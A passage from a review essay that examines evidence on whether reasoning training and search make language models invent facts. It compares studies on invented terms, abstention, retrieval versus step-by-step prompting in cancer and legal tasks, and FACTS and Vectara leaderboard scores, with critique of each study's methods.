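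The models trained with different recipes also differed in data, size and developer, and Yao and colleagues trained none of them. R1 had the complete training and still did worse than V3 on Li and Ng's tests, which is evidence against a simple rule. Surveys have not resolved this. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents it as an open debate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites Yao and colleagues as consistently finding more hallucination in reasoning models, but four pairs in their study improved.

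Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, set out what it would take to settle the question. A single change to a model, with everything else held fixed, would have to produce both of these results:

$$\Delta R > \delta_R \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta F < -\delta_F$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the change in reasoning ability, $\Delta F$ is the change in factual reliability, and $\delta_R$ and $\delta_F$ are the smallest changes in each that matter. A training experiment would have to start both versions from the same model and test them on the same questions with the same grader. Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources and found none that met this standard, even with looser statistical requirements. The pairs above fail it because their data, rewards and training methods all changed at once.

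As Yu and colleagues stress, this leaves the trade-off unproven but doesn't rule it out. The standard is right for deciding whether reasoning training causes fabrication, but it is stricter than necessary for choosing between V3 and R1. R1's extra false claims matter for that choice whichever part of the training produced them.

### Invented terms and unanswerable questions

Questions about things that don't exist directly test whether a model declines to answer, because it can't know anything about them. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) used a program to take real terms and names apart and recombine them into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". The program discarded any that appeared in a collection of over 2 trillion tokens of text. The models then had to say whether each thing exists, what it means, or when or where it originated.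 Any response other than an abstention counted as a hallucination. The table gives the rates for invented terms.

| Model | Whether it exists (%) | Meaning (%) | Date (%) | Place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6 | 10.9 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
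| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 |

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more. The first three rows show the models they class as reasoning models, whose rates for meaning, date and place are far above Qwen's. But Gemma, which they don't class as a reasoning model, invented more than any of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before answering by default, though the paper's table lists it separately, and it invented far fewer dates and places. The DeepSeek model would be best compared with Qwen 2.5 32B, but Jung and Gonen tested only the 7B version. Size may matter, because Qwen 3 32B invented more than Qwen 3 14B on every type of question. Models that declined most often on invented terms, including Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to decline more often on real ones.

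The difference between the columns is more informative than the ranking. When asked directly, GPT-OSS hardly ever claimed that an invented term was real. When the question assumed the term existed, it supplied a meaning, date or place in roughly 30% to 73% of cases, depending on the question and the level of effort. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models' internal states distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones even when the models fail to abstain. In both cases, the model seems to have the information it needs to decline, but it often answers anyway.

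Kirichenko and colleagues, who found the 24% average drop in abstention mentioned earlier, tested a wider range of unanswerable questions. Their 20 datasets include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the fields on which developers train reasoning models most heavily. An unanswerable problem might ask how long a train takes to travel 120 km without giving its speed. A model trained on thousands of complete problems may assume a speed and calculate an answer. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones.

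### Does longer thinking help?

GPT-OSS invented less when it reasoned more, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning itself caused invention. Its average rate of invention across Jung and Gonen's eight combinations of question and subject fell from 49% at low effort to 36% at medium effort, and all eight rates fell. These rates cover only responses that reached a final answer, and at medium and high effort the model often ran out of space first. If most of those unfinished responses would have ended in inventions, the improvement is smaller than it looks.

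*Thinking to Recall* found that thinking can also help a model recall facts, including some it would be very unlikely to recall otherwise. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has stored but can't recall directly from facts that it never stored. In models trained to think, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the first kind but only 5% to 15% of the second. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest.

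Suppose a model fails on 100 questions without thinking, but has stored the answers to 60 of them. If thinking lets it answer half of those 60 and a tenth of the other 40, it gets 34 right. Of the remaining 66 questions, 36 are about facts it never stored. Whether it declines to answer those or invents answers depends on how readily it abstains, which better recall does not improve. Thinking can therefore raise a model's score on every factual test that counts only correct answers, while the model still invents many answers.

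*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and search-engine questions and concluded that, by default, they don't reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. An explicit instruction to think step by step could still help on these questions, though it was unnecessary for mathematics.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), the broadest test of thinking time, gave 14 reasoning models closed-book questions. For most of them, thinking longer did not consistently improve accuracy or reduce hallucination. GPT-5 mini hallucinated more when it thought longer. Models sometimes formed an early belief and then made up details to support it. Yu and colleagues add that thinking time can change how willing a model is to answer, so errors may not rise or fall steadily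 as thinking time increases.

The cleanest comparisons use one model with its thinking switched on and off, because the training is then identical. In Yao and colleagues' data, switching on thinking raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 0.9 points on SimpleQA and 4.0 on TriviaQA. Accuracy can rise overall even when some right answers turn wrong, as in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*.

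Newer models show a similar mix of gains and losses. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 on questions about a described world whose facts the evaluators controlled. Some questions required only a careful reading of the description, while others required working out what would happen next.

| Model | Reading errors, thinking off → on (%) | Prediction errors, thinking off → on (%) |
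|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 → 1.1 | 19.7 → 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7 → 1.7 | 20.1 → 25.2 |

Thinking cut reading errors by more than half, but there were few to begin with. The hypothesis for the results in the second column is that a long prediction gives the model more chances to make up plausible intermediate events. If correct, this matters for analysis, where people often want to know what follows from the facts as well as the facts themselves.

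### Why reasoning training could add errors

The simplest explanation is the training reward. If it depends only on the final answer, "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer, so training favours guessing. Kalai and colleagues criticise benchmarks for rewarding guesses in the same way, but a training reward directly changes the model's parameters. Hu and colleagues conclude from two studies that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to abstain, even on unanswerable questions.

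Li and Ng offer a more mathematical account. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. In the simplest version of the training, a wrong attempt leaves the parameters unchanged and a right one pushes them towards that answer. If $p$ is small, the training consists of long stretches of nothing and occasional large jumps. The size of the random variation compared with the average push is

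$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

At $p = 50\%$ this ratio is 1, and at $p = 1\%$ it is about 10, so training on hard questions is erratic. Li and Ng argue that the model must also keep trying varied answers to find those that earn a reward, which raises the risk of hallucination. Finally, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training does not push it away from that answer.

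The last point explains why an existing error might survive training, but not why training would create new ones. Common training methods also differ from this simple version because they compare several attempts at the same question and push the model away from the below-average ones, though this still does nothing when every attempt fails. The explanation is plausible for hard questions but doesn't predict the size of the effect.

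Training may also damage a model's signals of uncertainty. Yao and colleagues asked models each trivia question 10 times and used the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. They calculated the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap narrowed from 0.146 to 0.120 for one model with complete training, but widened by 0.015 to 0.073 in the three partly trained models they report. A model whose confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy will have trouble declining the questions it would get wrong. Yao and colleagues also report that they could no longer read uncertainty reliably from the internal states of partly trained models. But the published scores for that experiment are nearly identical to the TriviaQA accuracies, so they can't count as separate evidence.

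Errors in the chain of reasoning are another possible cause. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps. They did not examine questions that only R1 had answered correctly, where its reasoning might have avoided V3's mistakes. *Thinking to Recall* links invented facts in the reasoning to wrong final answers. Yu and colleagues point out that the researchers observed these invented facts rather than inserting them, so another factor, such as low confidence, could have led to both the invented fact and the wrong answer.

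Yu and colleagues consider the reward the better supported of these explanations. They rate the evidence that unchecked claims build up over a long chain as limited or mixed, since a longer chain also gives a model more chances to correct itself. But they say the reward explanation still lacks a decisive experiment, which would train copies of one model with different, randomly assigned rewards and keep everything else the same. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a small model to reason and rewarded it for true claims, which raised its precision by 23 points. A model can therefore reason at length and still invent less, at least when its reward depends on the facts.

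### Book questions and "high accuracy–high hallucination"

Most of these tests grade only the answer. Liu, Lu and Wei, in *Survey on Hallucination in Reasoning Large Language Model*, also graded the reasoning, on a task closer to analysis. They gave six reasoning models 50 multiple-choice questions about 14 books on the Chinese secondary-school curriculum, including *Journey to the West* and *Jane Eyre*. The questions covered plot details, character, theme, style and logical inference. Each model had to choose one answer and explain its reasoning in detail. They counted misreadings, fabricated text, faulty logic and errors of form as hallucinations.

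| Model | Correct answers (%) | Hallucination in the reasoning (%) | Correct answers with a hallucination in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 26 | 5 of 42 |
| Kimi 1.5 | 72 | 34 | 3 of 36 |
| ChatGPT o1 | 72 | 70 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70 | 52 | 11 of 35 |
| ERNIE Bot X1 | 70 | 42 | 6 of 35 |
| Grok 3 | 60 | 54 | 7 of 30 |

The team describes o1 as having a "high accuracy–high hallucination" pattern. o1 and Kimi each answered 36 questions correctly, but the reasoning was flawed in 22 of o1's correct answers, compared with 3 of Kimi's. A test that graded only the answers would have rated the models equally, even though a teacher who used o1's explanations in class would have passed on far more mistakes.

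Only o1 showed that pattern. Across the six models, higher accuracy tended to go with fewer hallucinations, though six models are too few to establish a trend. The link is much stronger for individual answers. The answer was right in 160 of the 161 cases where the reasoning was sound, and in 54 of the 139 where it was flawed. Part of that difference may come from the grading, because a grader who knows an answer is wrong will look harder for a flaw in the reasoning.

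The comparison between models has other weaknesses. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, while DeepSeek showed R1's in full, so the researchers were not grading the same kind of text. R1 also helped check the grading, including that of its own answers, although people made the final decisions. The books and questions were Chinese school material, and the three Chinese models had the lowest hallucination rates. The test included no non-reasoning models, so it can't show whether reasoning training made any of the models hallucinate more.

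Logical inference questions produced some of the most hallucinations, 34 in 30 answers, and 18 of these were fabricated text. Creative interpretation questions produced the fewest, about 8 in 30 answers, perhaps because a general reading of a book depends less on exact details. Misreading and fabrication occurred together 33 times. Liu, Lu and Wei think the model usually misread a character or an event first, then made up parts of the plot that fitted the mistake.

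## Which method does better on the same questions?

Retrieval does better than step-by-step prompting when a model lacks the facts, but worse when the model has the facts and reasons badly from them. The tests described so far can't establish this, because most compared one method with a plain prompt, and each used its own questions and grading. A few studies ran both methods on the same questions. A study about cancer is the most informative of these because its graders separated fabricated answers from refusals.

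### Cancer questions with and without documents

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering Strategies in Microsatellite Instability Cancers*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 511 questions about tumours whose cells fail to repair certain copying errors in their DNA. Two clinical experts wrote 250 of the questions from published treatment guidelines. They took the other 261, which cover newer research, from a database of findings the team had compiled from 492 papers. All the questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, and the team made an open-ended version of each by removing the options.

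The team tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 with a plain prompt, a step-by-step prompt, a multi-expert prompt and a retrieval prompt. In the multi-expert prompt, the team told the model to imagine three medical experts who each reason through the question, then discuss it and agree on an answer. The retrieval prompt included the three passages that best matched the question, and the model could also use its own knowledge. The team ran this prompt with passages from the guidelines, from the research database and from both. None of the published prompt templates includes an option to decline to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons by default, so its results with the plain prompt also involve reasoning.

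The two experts graded every answer separately before settling their disagreements. Their agreement on accuracy had a kappa of 0.90, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The questions were much harder without the answer options. On the guideline questions, Claude's accuracy with the plain prompt dropped from 93.6% to 71.6%. Retrieval helped most in this open format. On the open research questions, Claude answered 63.6% correctly with the multi-expert prompt, 89.3% with passages from the research database and 89.7% with passages from both sources. The last two scores differ by one question.

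Zhang and colleagues count every answer that isn't correct as an error and classify each error as a fabrication or a refusal. Without retrieval, fabrications often made up more than 85% of the errors on the research questions. With retrieval, that share fell and refusals increased. A smaller share of the errors doesn't necessarily mean fewer fabrications, but Claude almost certainly fabricated less with retrieval. With both sources, it failed to answer 10.3% of the open research questions correctly, so it can't have fabricated answers to more than 10.3% of them. With the multi-expert prompt, it failed on 36.4%. If 85% of those failures were fabrications, it invented answers to 31% of the questions. Retrieval therefore raised Claude's accuracy by 26 percentage points and probably cut its fabrication rate by at least 20 points.

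The experts attributed most of the errors without retrieval to missing knowledge. Zhang and colleagues reported a share of 55.5% in an earlier version of the study, which had 500 questions. The method may overstate this share because each error got only one label and the experts considered missing knowledge before faulty reasoning, so an answer with both problems counted as missing knowledge. With retrieval, errors most often occurred because the search failed to find the right passage.

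Missing knowledge can also look like poor reasoning. Questions about how tumours respond to chemotherapy require a model to weigh several pieces of evidence. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o answered only 7 of the 21 open questions on this topic correctly. Adding passages from both sources produced a statistically significant improvement (p < 0.001). If that test covered the same 21 questions, GPT-4o must have answered at least 18 correctly with the passages. So it could weigh the evidence well enough once it had it. The improvement was less certain for Gemini and not significant for Claude.

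The test favoured retrieval, because Zhang and colleagues wrote the research questions from the same database that the retrieval system searched. They acknowledge this and plan an independent test with real clinical data. They also say that the version with both sources included step-by-step reasoning, although the published template doesn't show it. If that version did include it, there is little sign that it helped, since the version with only the research database scored just one question lower.

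The guideline questions are less useful for measuring fabrication because they had no "don't know" option. Nearly every error on them was a fabrication, but models had to guess when uncertain, so the results don't show how often they would have declined to answer if allowed to.

### Passages from the wrong guidelines

In one case from the same study, accuracy and fabrication both fell. The team gave Claude the 261 research questions in multiple-choice form, along with passages from the general guidelines, which often didn't cover the questions. Claude got 190 right (72.8%), leaving 71 errors. Of these errors, 35.2% were fabrications, 57.7% were refusals that the experts called justified because the passages didn't contain the answer, and 7.0% were false refusals, in which the passages did contain it.

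With the plain prompt, 97.2% of Claude's errors were fabrications. Zhang and colleagues report that the guideline passages lowered Claude's accuracy, so the plain prompt must have led to fewer than 71 errors. With fewer than 71 errors, only 35 fabrications out of 36 errors rounds to 97.2%, so Claude got the other 225 questions right.

| Claude's answers to 261 questions | Plain prompt | Guideline passages |
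|---|---|---|
| Correct | 225 (86.2%) | 190 (72.8%) |
| Fabricated | 35 (13.4%) | 25 (9.6%) |
| Refused | 1 (0.4%) | 46 (17.6%) |

The number of fabrications fell from 35 to 25, a change small enough that chance may explain some of it. Fabrication's share of errors fell much more, from 97% to 35%, mainly because 45 more refusals counted as errors. Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate is the same measure and is just as easy to misread.

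Claude lost 35 right answers in exchange for 10 fewer fabrications. With $\lambda$ as the penalty for a wrong answer, the guideline passages gave the better score only if

$$190 - 25\lambda > 225 - 35\lambda$$

which means $\lambda > 3.5$. A doctor might accept that trade, but a better collection of documents made it unnecessary. With passages from the research database, Claude answered 89.3% of the same questions correctly even without the multiple-choice options.

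Fasolino's small model also gave fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones with retrieval, but it was strictly instructed to use only the passages. Claude was allowed to use its own knowledge and still refused 46 questions. It had failed on only 36 with the plain prompt, so at least 10 of the refusals were on questions it had answered correctly without passages. In this study, a refusal counts as "justified" whenever the passages lack the answer, even if the model could have answered correctly without them.

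GPT-4o also did badly with the guidelines. On questions about research findings published after its training data ended, its accuracy was 76.3% with the plain prompt and no search, 55.3% with guideline passages and 97.4% with passages from the research database. The percentages suggest that there were only 38 questions, in which case GPT-4o got 21 right with the guidelines and 37 right with the database. That difference is far too large to be chance.

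### Both methods in one prompt

A prompt can include retrieved passages and ask the model to write out its steps. *Improving the Reliability of LLMs* (Kumar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) compared this combination with each method alone, using 500 questions from each of three test sets. The paper reports that every method beat the plain prompt and that the combination beat either method alone. With the combination, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a hallucination rate of 11% on HaluEval, which the paper used as a set of general questions for the model to answer in its own words.

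That 11% error rate comes from unusually easy conditions. HaluEval includes a passage that supports the correct answer to each question, and the team pasted that passage directly into the prompt. The result is therefore closer to the error rate of a model given the right passage than to that of a working retrieval system, which has to find the passage first.

The scoring is also doubtful. Kumar and colleagues describe a rule that turns the model's answer and the reference answer into embeddings, $v$ and $r$, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

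$$S = \frac{v \cdot r}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

An answer counts as factual if $S$ is above 0.5, a threshold the team chose by trial and error. $S$ measures resemblance to a reference answer, so the false "Mary Shelley died in 1881" would probably pass if the reference were "Mary Shelley died in 1851". A correct answer at the end of a long explanation might fail because it looks so different from a short reference. "I don't know" would probably count as a hallucination. The team describes this rule for a version that asked the model each question nine times and used the majority answer. If the other versions used the rule too, the 11% could be too high or too low.

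Another method in the same study, self-verification, had an equally low rate on HaluEval and the best scores on the other two sets, about 90% and 80%. In this version, the model answered a question and then judged whether its answer was right, but the prompt for the second step included the correct answer from the test set. The model only had to compare the two answers, which is unnecessary for anyone who already has the correct one.

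In *Combining Retrieval-Augmented Text Generation with LLMs for Reading Content Recommendations*, Kim and Maciąg (2026) tested plain prompts, step-by-step prompts and prompts with a few worked examples, each with and without web results. Three models wrote short texts at a chosen reading level in response to 30 questions from real Google searches, such as how many breeds of pig there are in the UK. GPT-4.1 graded the texts for relevance and for groundedness, meaning how well the supplied information supported them.

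Web results raised groundedness by 26 to 35 points. Some of that gain came from the test's design, because the grading instructions required a link between the answer and at least one retrieved fact. A model without web results has no retrieved facts, so it could lose points for a true answer from memory. The gain is good evidence that the models used the web pages, but it doesn't show how many false claims the pages prevented.

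The type of prompt mattered less once the models had web results. Step-by-step prompts still scored highest overall, but the differences were small. We would expect this if the models had mostly lacked facts, but it could also mean that scores with retrieval were already too close to the maximum for any prompt to improve them much. With only 30 questions, the ranking of the prompts could easily change if the test were repeated.

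### Small models and a disagreement about tulips

Step-by-step prompting had its clearest win in a test of facts the models could already judge correctly. In *OnionEval*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) first asked models to judge simple statements, such as "Tulip flowers are generally black." They then put the same facts into short stories. In one, a book describes tulips as generally black, but a reader called Mike thinks they are generally purple. The model had to say whether Mike was right, and the test counted purple as the true answer. Between the simple statements and the stories, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 0.15% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90.7% to 0.9% for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

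The two models reached 69.5% and 74.9% with a step-by-step prompt, but only 7.0% and 5.4% with retrieval, even though the true statements came from the retrieved sentences. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models needed guidance in reasoning, not more knowledge.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the test exaggerates the difference. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so a score near zero points to a systematic problem, such as a misunderstanding of the format. In the simple version, "yes" meant that the statement was wrong, while in the story it meant that Mike was right. If Mike is always right, as he is in the published examples, a model that always answers "no" scores zero.

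The length limit could also have caused failures. The main test cut off every response after 32 tokens and counted anything other than a clear yes or no as an error. The published instructions for the story were to think step by step and also to reply only "yes" or "no". A model that followed the first instruction would probably have reached the limit before answering. If the team raised the limit only for the step-by-step runs, part of the improvement came from the higher limit.

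A prompt with five solved examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 66.0%, almost as high as the step-by-step prompt did. Examples show a model what kind of answer to give, so a misunderstood format could explain much of its original failure. The examples helped Llama 3.2 3B much less, and it reached only 19.5%, so the written steps seem to have helped the smaller model in some way beyond showing the answer format.

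Sun and colleagues also give two different sets of baselines. Their main table has the 0.9% and 0.15% above, but their discussion has 23.9% and 0.03%. Whether retrieval helped or harmed the smaller model depends on which set is right. Step-by-step prompting beats retrieval by more than 60 points for both models with either baseline. But the test counted only errors of judgement on yes-or-no questions, not invented claims in the reasoning.

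### Records, calculations and legal work

Users often want analysis of a document they already have, and *Med-HEAL* (2026) tested this case with questions about hospital discharge summaries. Retrieval, which here seems to have meant adding solved examples to the prompt, made little or no difference to any of the models. Step-by-step prompts raised a DeepSeek model's score from 76.9% to 78.3% and Qwen3's from a little over 89% to 94.3%, but some other models got slightly worse.

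Both gains came from a prompt that asked for the conclusion first and the reasoning afterwards. Steps that a model writes after its conclusion can't have helped it reach that conclusion, so the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps the wording of the instruction or reasoning the model did before it began its answer.

In financial calculations, the kind of material retrieved made a large difference. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) compared passages from financial articles with short Python functions that each carry out a particular calculation. Accuracy was 83.2% without retrieval. The article passages lowered it to 82.8% in one setting and 81.9% in another, a loss of only a few questions. The functions raised it to 85.3% and 90.8% in the same settings. When a model also wrote the search request and chose the most useful functions from the results, accuracy rose to 87.0% and 91.6%.

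A function contains the steps for calculating a bond's yield, while an article may only explain what the yield is. Retrieval can therefore correct faulty reasoning as well as supply missing knowledge, if it finds a method and not just more background. These figures compare types of retrieved material, so they don't show whether writing out the steps without retrieval would have done as well.

For legal work, the closest comparison is the trial of Vincent AI and o1-preview by Schwarcz and colleagues. LawNext's *another new study of legal ai shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports that 127 law students completed six assignments. Work done with Vincent AI contained 3 hallucinations in total, and work done with o1-preview contained 11. If both tools were equally prone to hallucinating, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time, so the difference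 is only suggestive.

The reasoning model improved the quality of the legal analysis in three of the six assignments. It improved accuracy in only one, where the researchers gave students a single complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) to analyse. That fits the pattern in the other tests, because the students already had the facts and had to draw conclusions from them. But the trial compared two finished products, each with its own underlying model, and Vincent AI also supplied ready-made prompts, so the effects of retrieval and reasoning can't be separated.

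### Missing knowledge or faulty inference?

The table lists the tests that ran both methods on the same questions. It includes the legal trial, although that trial compared tools rather than prompts.

| Test | What the model mainly needed | Result | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open cancer research questions, Claude Opus 4 | Specialist facts | 63.6% correct with the multi-expert prompt, 89.3% with the research database | Retrieval |
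| General questions from HaluEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Facts, which the test supplied | 11% hallucinated with both methods together | The combination |
| Short texts on 30 search questions, three models | General facts | Retrieval raised groundedness by 26 to 35 points | Retrieval |
| Known facts in a story, Llama 3.2 3B | Inference | 74.9% correct with steps, 5.4% with retrieval | Step-by-step |
| Known facts in a story, Llama 3.1 8B | Inference | 69.5% correct with steps, 7.0% with retrieval | Step-by-step |
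| Questions about discharge summaries, several models | Careful reading | Mixed results with steps, little or no gain with retrieved examples | Neither |
| Six legal assignments, law students | Both | 11 hallucinations but deeper analysis with o1-preview, 3 with Vincent AI | Depends on the task |

The case for retrieval when a model lacks knowledge is strong, mainly because of the cancer study, where human experts graded the answers and the gains were large. It holds only if the documents cover the questions. The case for step-by-step prompting when a model reasons incorrectly is weaker in these direct comparisons, because it depends largely on two small models and a flawed test. But Sprague and colleagues found gains of 12 to 14 points on mathematics and symbolic tasks, which support the case because those problems usually supply all the facts a model needs.

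The methods differ more on fabrication, where retrieval does better. A retrieved passage gives the model facts and a reason to decline to answer when the passage lacks them. Written reasoning steps provide neither. On the cancer research questions, the models without retrieval still invented answers when they reasoned first.

A small test can show whether a model's errors come from missing knowledge or faulty inference. The tester takes 100 questions that the model got wrong, pastes the correct passage into each prompt by hand and asks again. If the model now answers 70 correctly, those 70 errors came from missing knowledge, and the other 30 probably came from faulty inference. In that case, a real search that finds the right passage 80% of the time would correct about 56 of the 100 errors, while written steps would correct about 30 at best. Retrieval would remain the better choice unless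 the search succeeded less than 43% of the time (30 out of 70). The tester should also rerun some questions that the model originally got right, because Claude got at least 35 such questions wrong when its passages came from the wrong guidelines.

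## What happens when a reasoning model works from documents or searches for itself?

The main commercial products now combine retrieval and reasoning. A reasoning model writes its own search requests, reads the results and can search again before it answers. On short factual questions, models give far fewer wrong answers this way than from memory. Errors are still common in longer answers with citations, and in many of them the cited source is real but doesn't support the sentence it accompanies.

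### The search loop

In the retrieval prompts described so far, a program runs one search before the model writes anything. In a search loop, the model can trigger a search at any point by writing a query in a set format. A program runs the search and adds the results to the text, which the model then continues.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of tests from Google, include a question that needs several steps: which of the films written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first? A successful run might go like this:

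1. The model works out what it needs, which is the creator's name, a list of the films he wrote and their release dates.
2. It remembers that David Chase created the series and searches for "David Chase films as screenwriter".
3. It reads a page that lists *Grave of the Vampire*, *Not Fade Away* (2012) and *The Many Saints of Newark* (2021), with no date for the first.
4. It searches for the missing date and finds 1972.
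5. It stops searching, because it now has all three dates.
6. It answers *Grave of the Vampire* and cites both pages.

A fabricated claim can enter at almost any of these steps. If the model had searched for Chase's first film as a director, it would have found articles about *Not Fade Away* and might have given that as its answer, citing an accurate article that doesn't mention his first screenplay. It could have made the same mistake by stopping after a page that lists only his recent films. Or it might have skipped the second search and filled in a date from memory, such as 1974. The final answer would still be right, but it would include a false date and cite a page that doesn't contain one.

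Li and colleagues distinguish knowledge-based hallucinations, such as the false date, from logic-based hallucinations, which are errors of inference. They argue that systems that combine search and reasoning can reduce both. In the example, another search could correct the date, and rereading the question could reveal that the model had searched for the wrong thing, but the model would have to detect a problem before doing either.

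Some research agents, which write long cited reports, split the work among several models. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines systems with a planner, several researchers that each supply a one-page note, and a writer that produces the report, and it traces errors to these parts. Each researcher's note has its own numbered references, so source 3 in one note may be a different page from source 3 in another. If the writer mixes up the numbers, it can attach a true sentence to the wrong page.

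### Summaries and answers from a supplied document

A model can also invent things when the right document is already in the prompt. Vectara, a company that sells tools for retrieval systems, has ranked models on this since 2023 and launched a harder version of its leaderboard in late 2025. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and technology, some of them 32,000 tokens long. Its instructions are to use only the passage, infer nothing and keep the summary to a fifth of the original length. Vectara's own detector, described earlier, scores each summary. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, leaving out articles the model declined to summarise.

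When the leaderboard launched, several leading reasoning models summarised less faithfully than some cheaper models, but the results do not show that reasoning was the cause. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's was only slightly higher. R1 and V3.2 are the closest to a matched pair, but V3.2 is a much later model and also has a reasoning mode. The two Gemini models differ in size and generation.

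The ban on inference may also count against reasoning models. If an article gives a company's profits for two years and the summary adds that they doubled, the summary breaks the rule even if the arithmetic is right. The detector's accuracy is also in doubt. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper on Vectara's original leaderboard, cites the limits of current detectors as the reason for developing a new judge. The judge is a language model that first reads human-labelled examples of hallucinations. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that detectors like Vectara's do poorly on a difficult set of human-labelled summaries.

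Google's FACTS Grounding test ranks the models differently. Each prompt includes a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and the model must answer a question, summarize or rewrite using only that text. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check each response, which fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. Evasive responses also fail, such as one that summarizes a detailed energy report by saying only that wind power is clean but has some challenges.

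Among OpenAI's models, the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 passed 45.6% of the time. The early reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did worse, at 36.2% and 29.3%, but GPT-5 reached 69.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, had the highest score, 74.2%. GPT-5 with thinking came first among 37 models in the University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a Chinese-language test that covered factual errors and departures from the context. Reasoning models can therefore be among the most or the least faithful to a document.

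The FACTS judges make many mistakes. Google's team compared them with human grades on 320 responses, and the published rates imply that the GPT-5 judge correctly flagged 46 of the 68 unsupported responses but wrongly failed 69 of the 252 supported ones. The Gemini judge correctly flagged 33 and wrongly failed 42. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little. The 33-point gap between o3 and GPT-5 is much harder to explain as judging error, although GPT-5 was one of the judges grading its own responses.

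### FACTS scores with and without search

Two other parts of FACTS use short questions. One has 2,104 closed-book questions, and the other has 1,884 questions that models answer using a search engine, which is the same for every model. The table shows seven of the 15 models. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the published shares of correct and declined answers.

| Model | Closed-book: correct / declined / wrong (%) | With search: correct / declined / wrong (%) | Searches per question |
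|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 / 1.4 / 22.2 | 83.8 / 4.4 / 11.8 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 / 13.3 / 31.0 | 77.7 / 9.1 / 13.2 | 4.3 |
| o3 | 57.0 / 1.9 / 41.1 | 74.8 / 7.3 / 17.9 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5 / 14.0 / 55.5 | 73.2 / 16.9 / 9.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 / 67.6 / 16.4 | 67.9 / 22.5 / 9.6 | 4.0 |
| o4-mini | 20.4 / 10.5 / 69.1 | 66.2 / 7.2 / 26.6 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 (non-reasoning) | 51.5 / 3.8 / 44.7 | 64.6 / 3.7 / 31.7 | 3.2 |

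All 15 models gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones on the search test than on the closed-book test. GPT-5 mini declined two-thirds of the closed-book questions. With search it declined far less often but, unlike GPT-4 Turbo on CRAG, also gave fewer wrong answers.

However, the two tests have different questions, so this isn't a true before-and-after comparison. To make both sets hard to answer from memory, Google dropped any closed-book question that one of five open models had answered correctly, and any search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered without searching. Most of the search questions also link several facts, so models would probably get few of them right from memory, though they might decline more of them. For one group of search questions, Cheng and colleagues report that earlier Gemini models scored 30% with search off and 38% with it on, using the same questions.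 That 8-point gain is much smaller than most of those in the table.

The o4-mini results are the most direct evidence on whether search removes the extra fabrication of reasoning models. Its share of wrong answers was 24 points higher than GPT-4.1's on the closed-book questions but 5 points lower on the search questions. o3 had only a small advantage over GPT-4.1 on the closed-book questions but a 14-point advantage with search. A small reasoning model stores few facts and often guesses, but it can apparently make good use of facts it finds.

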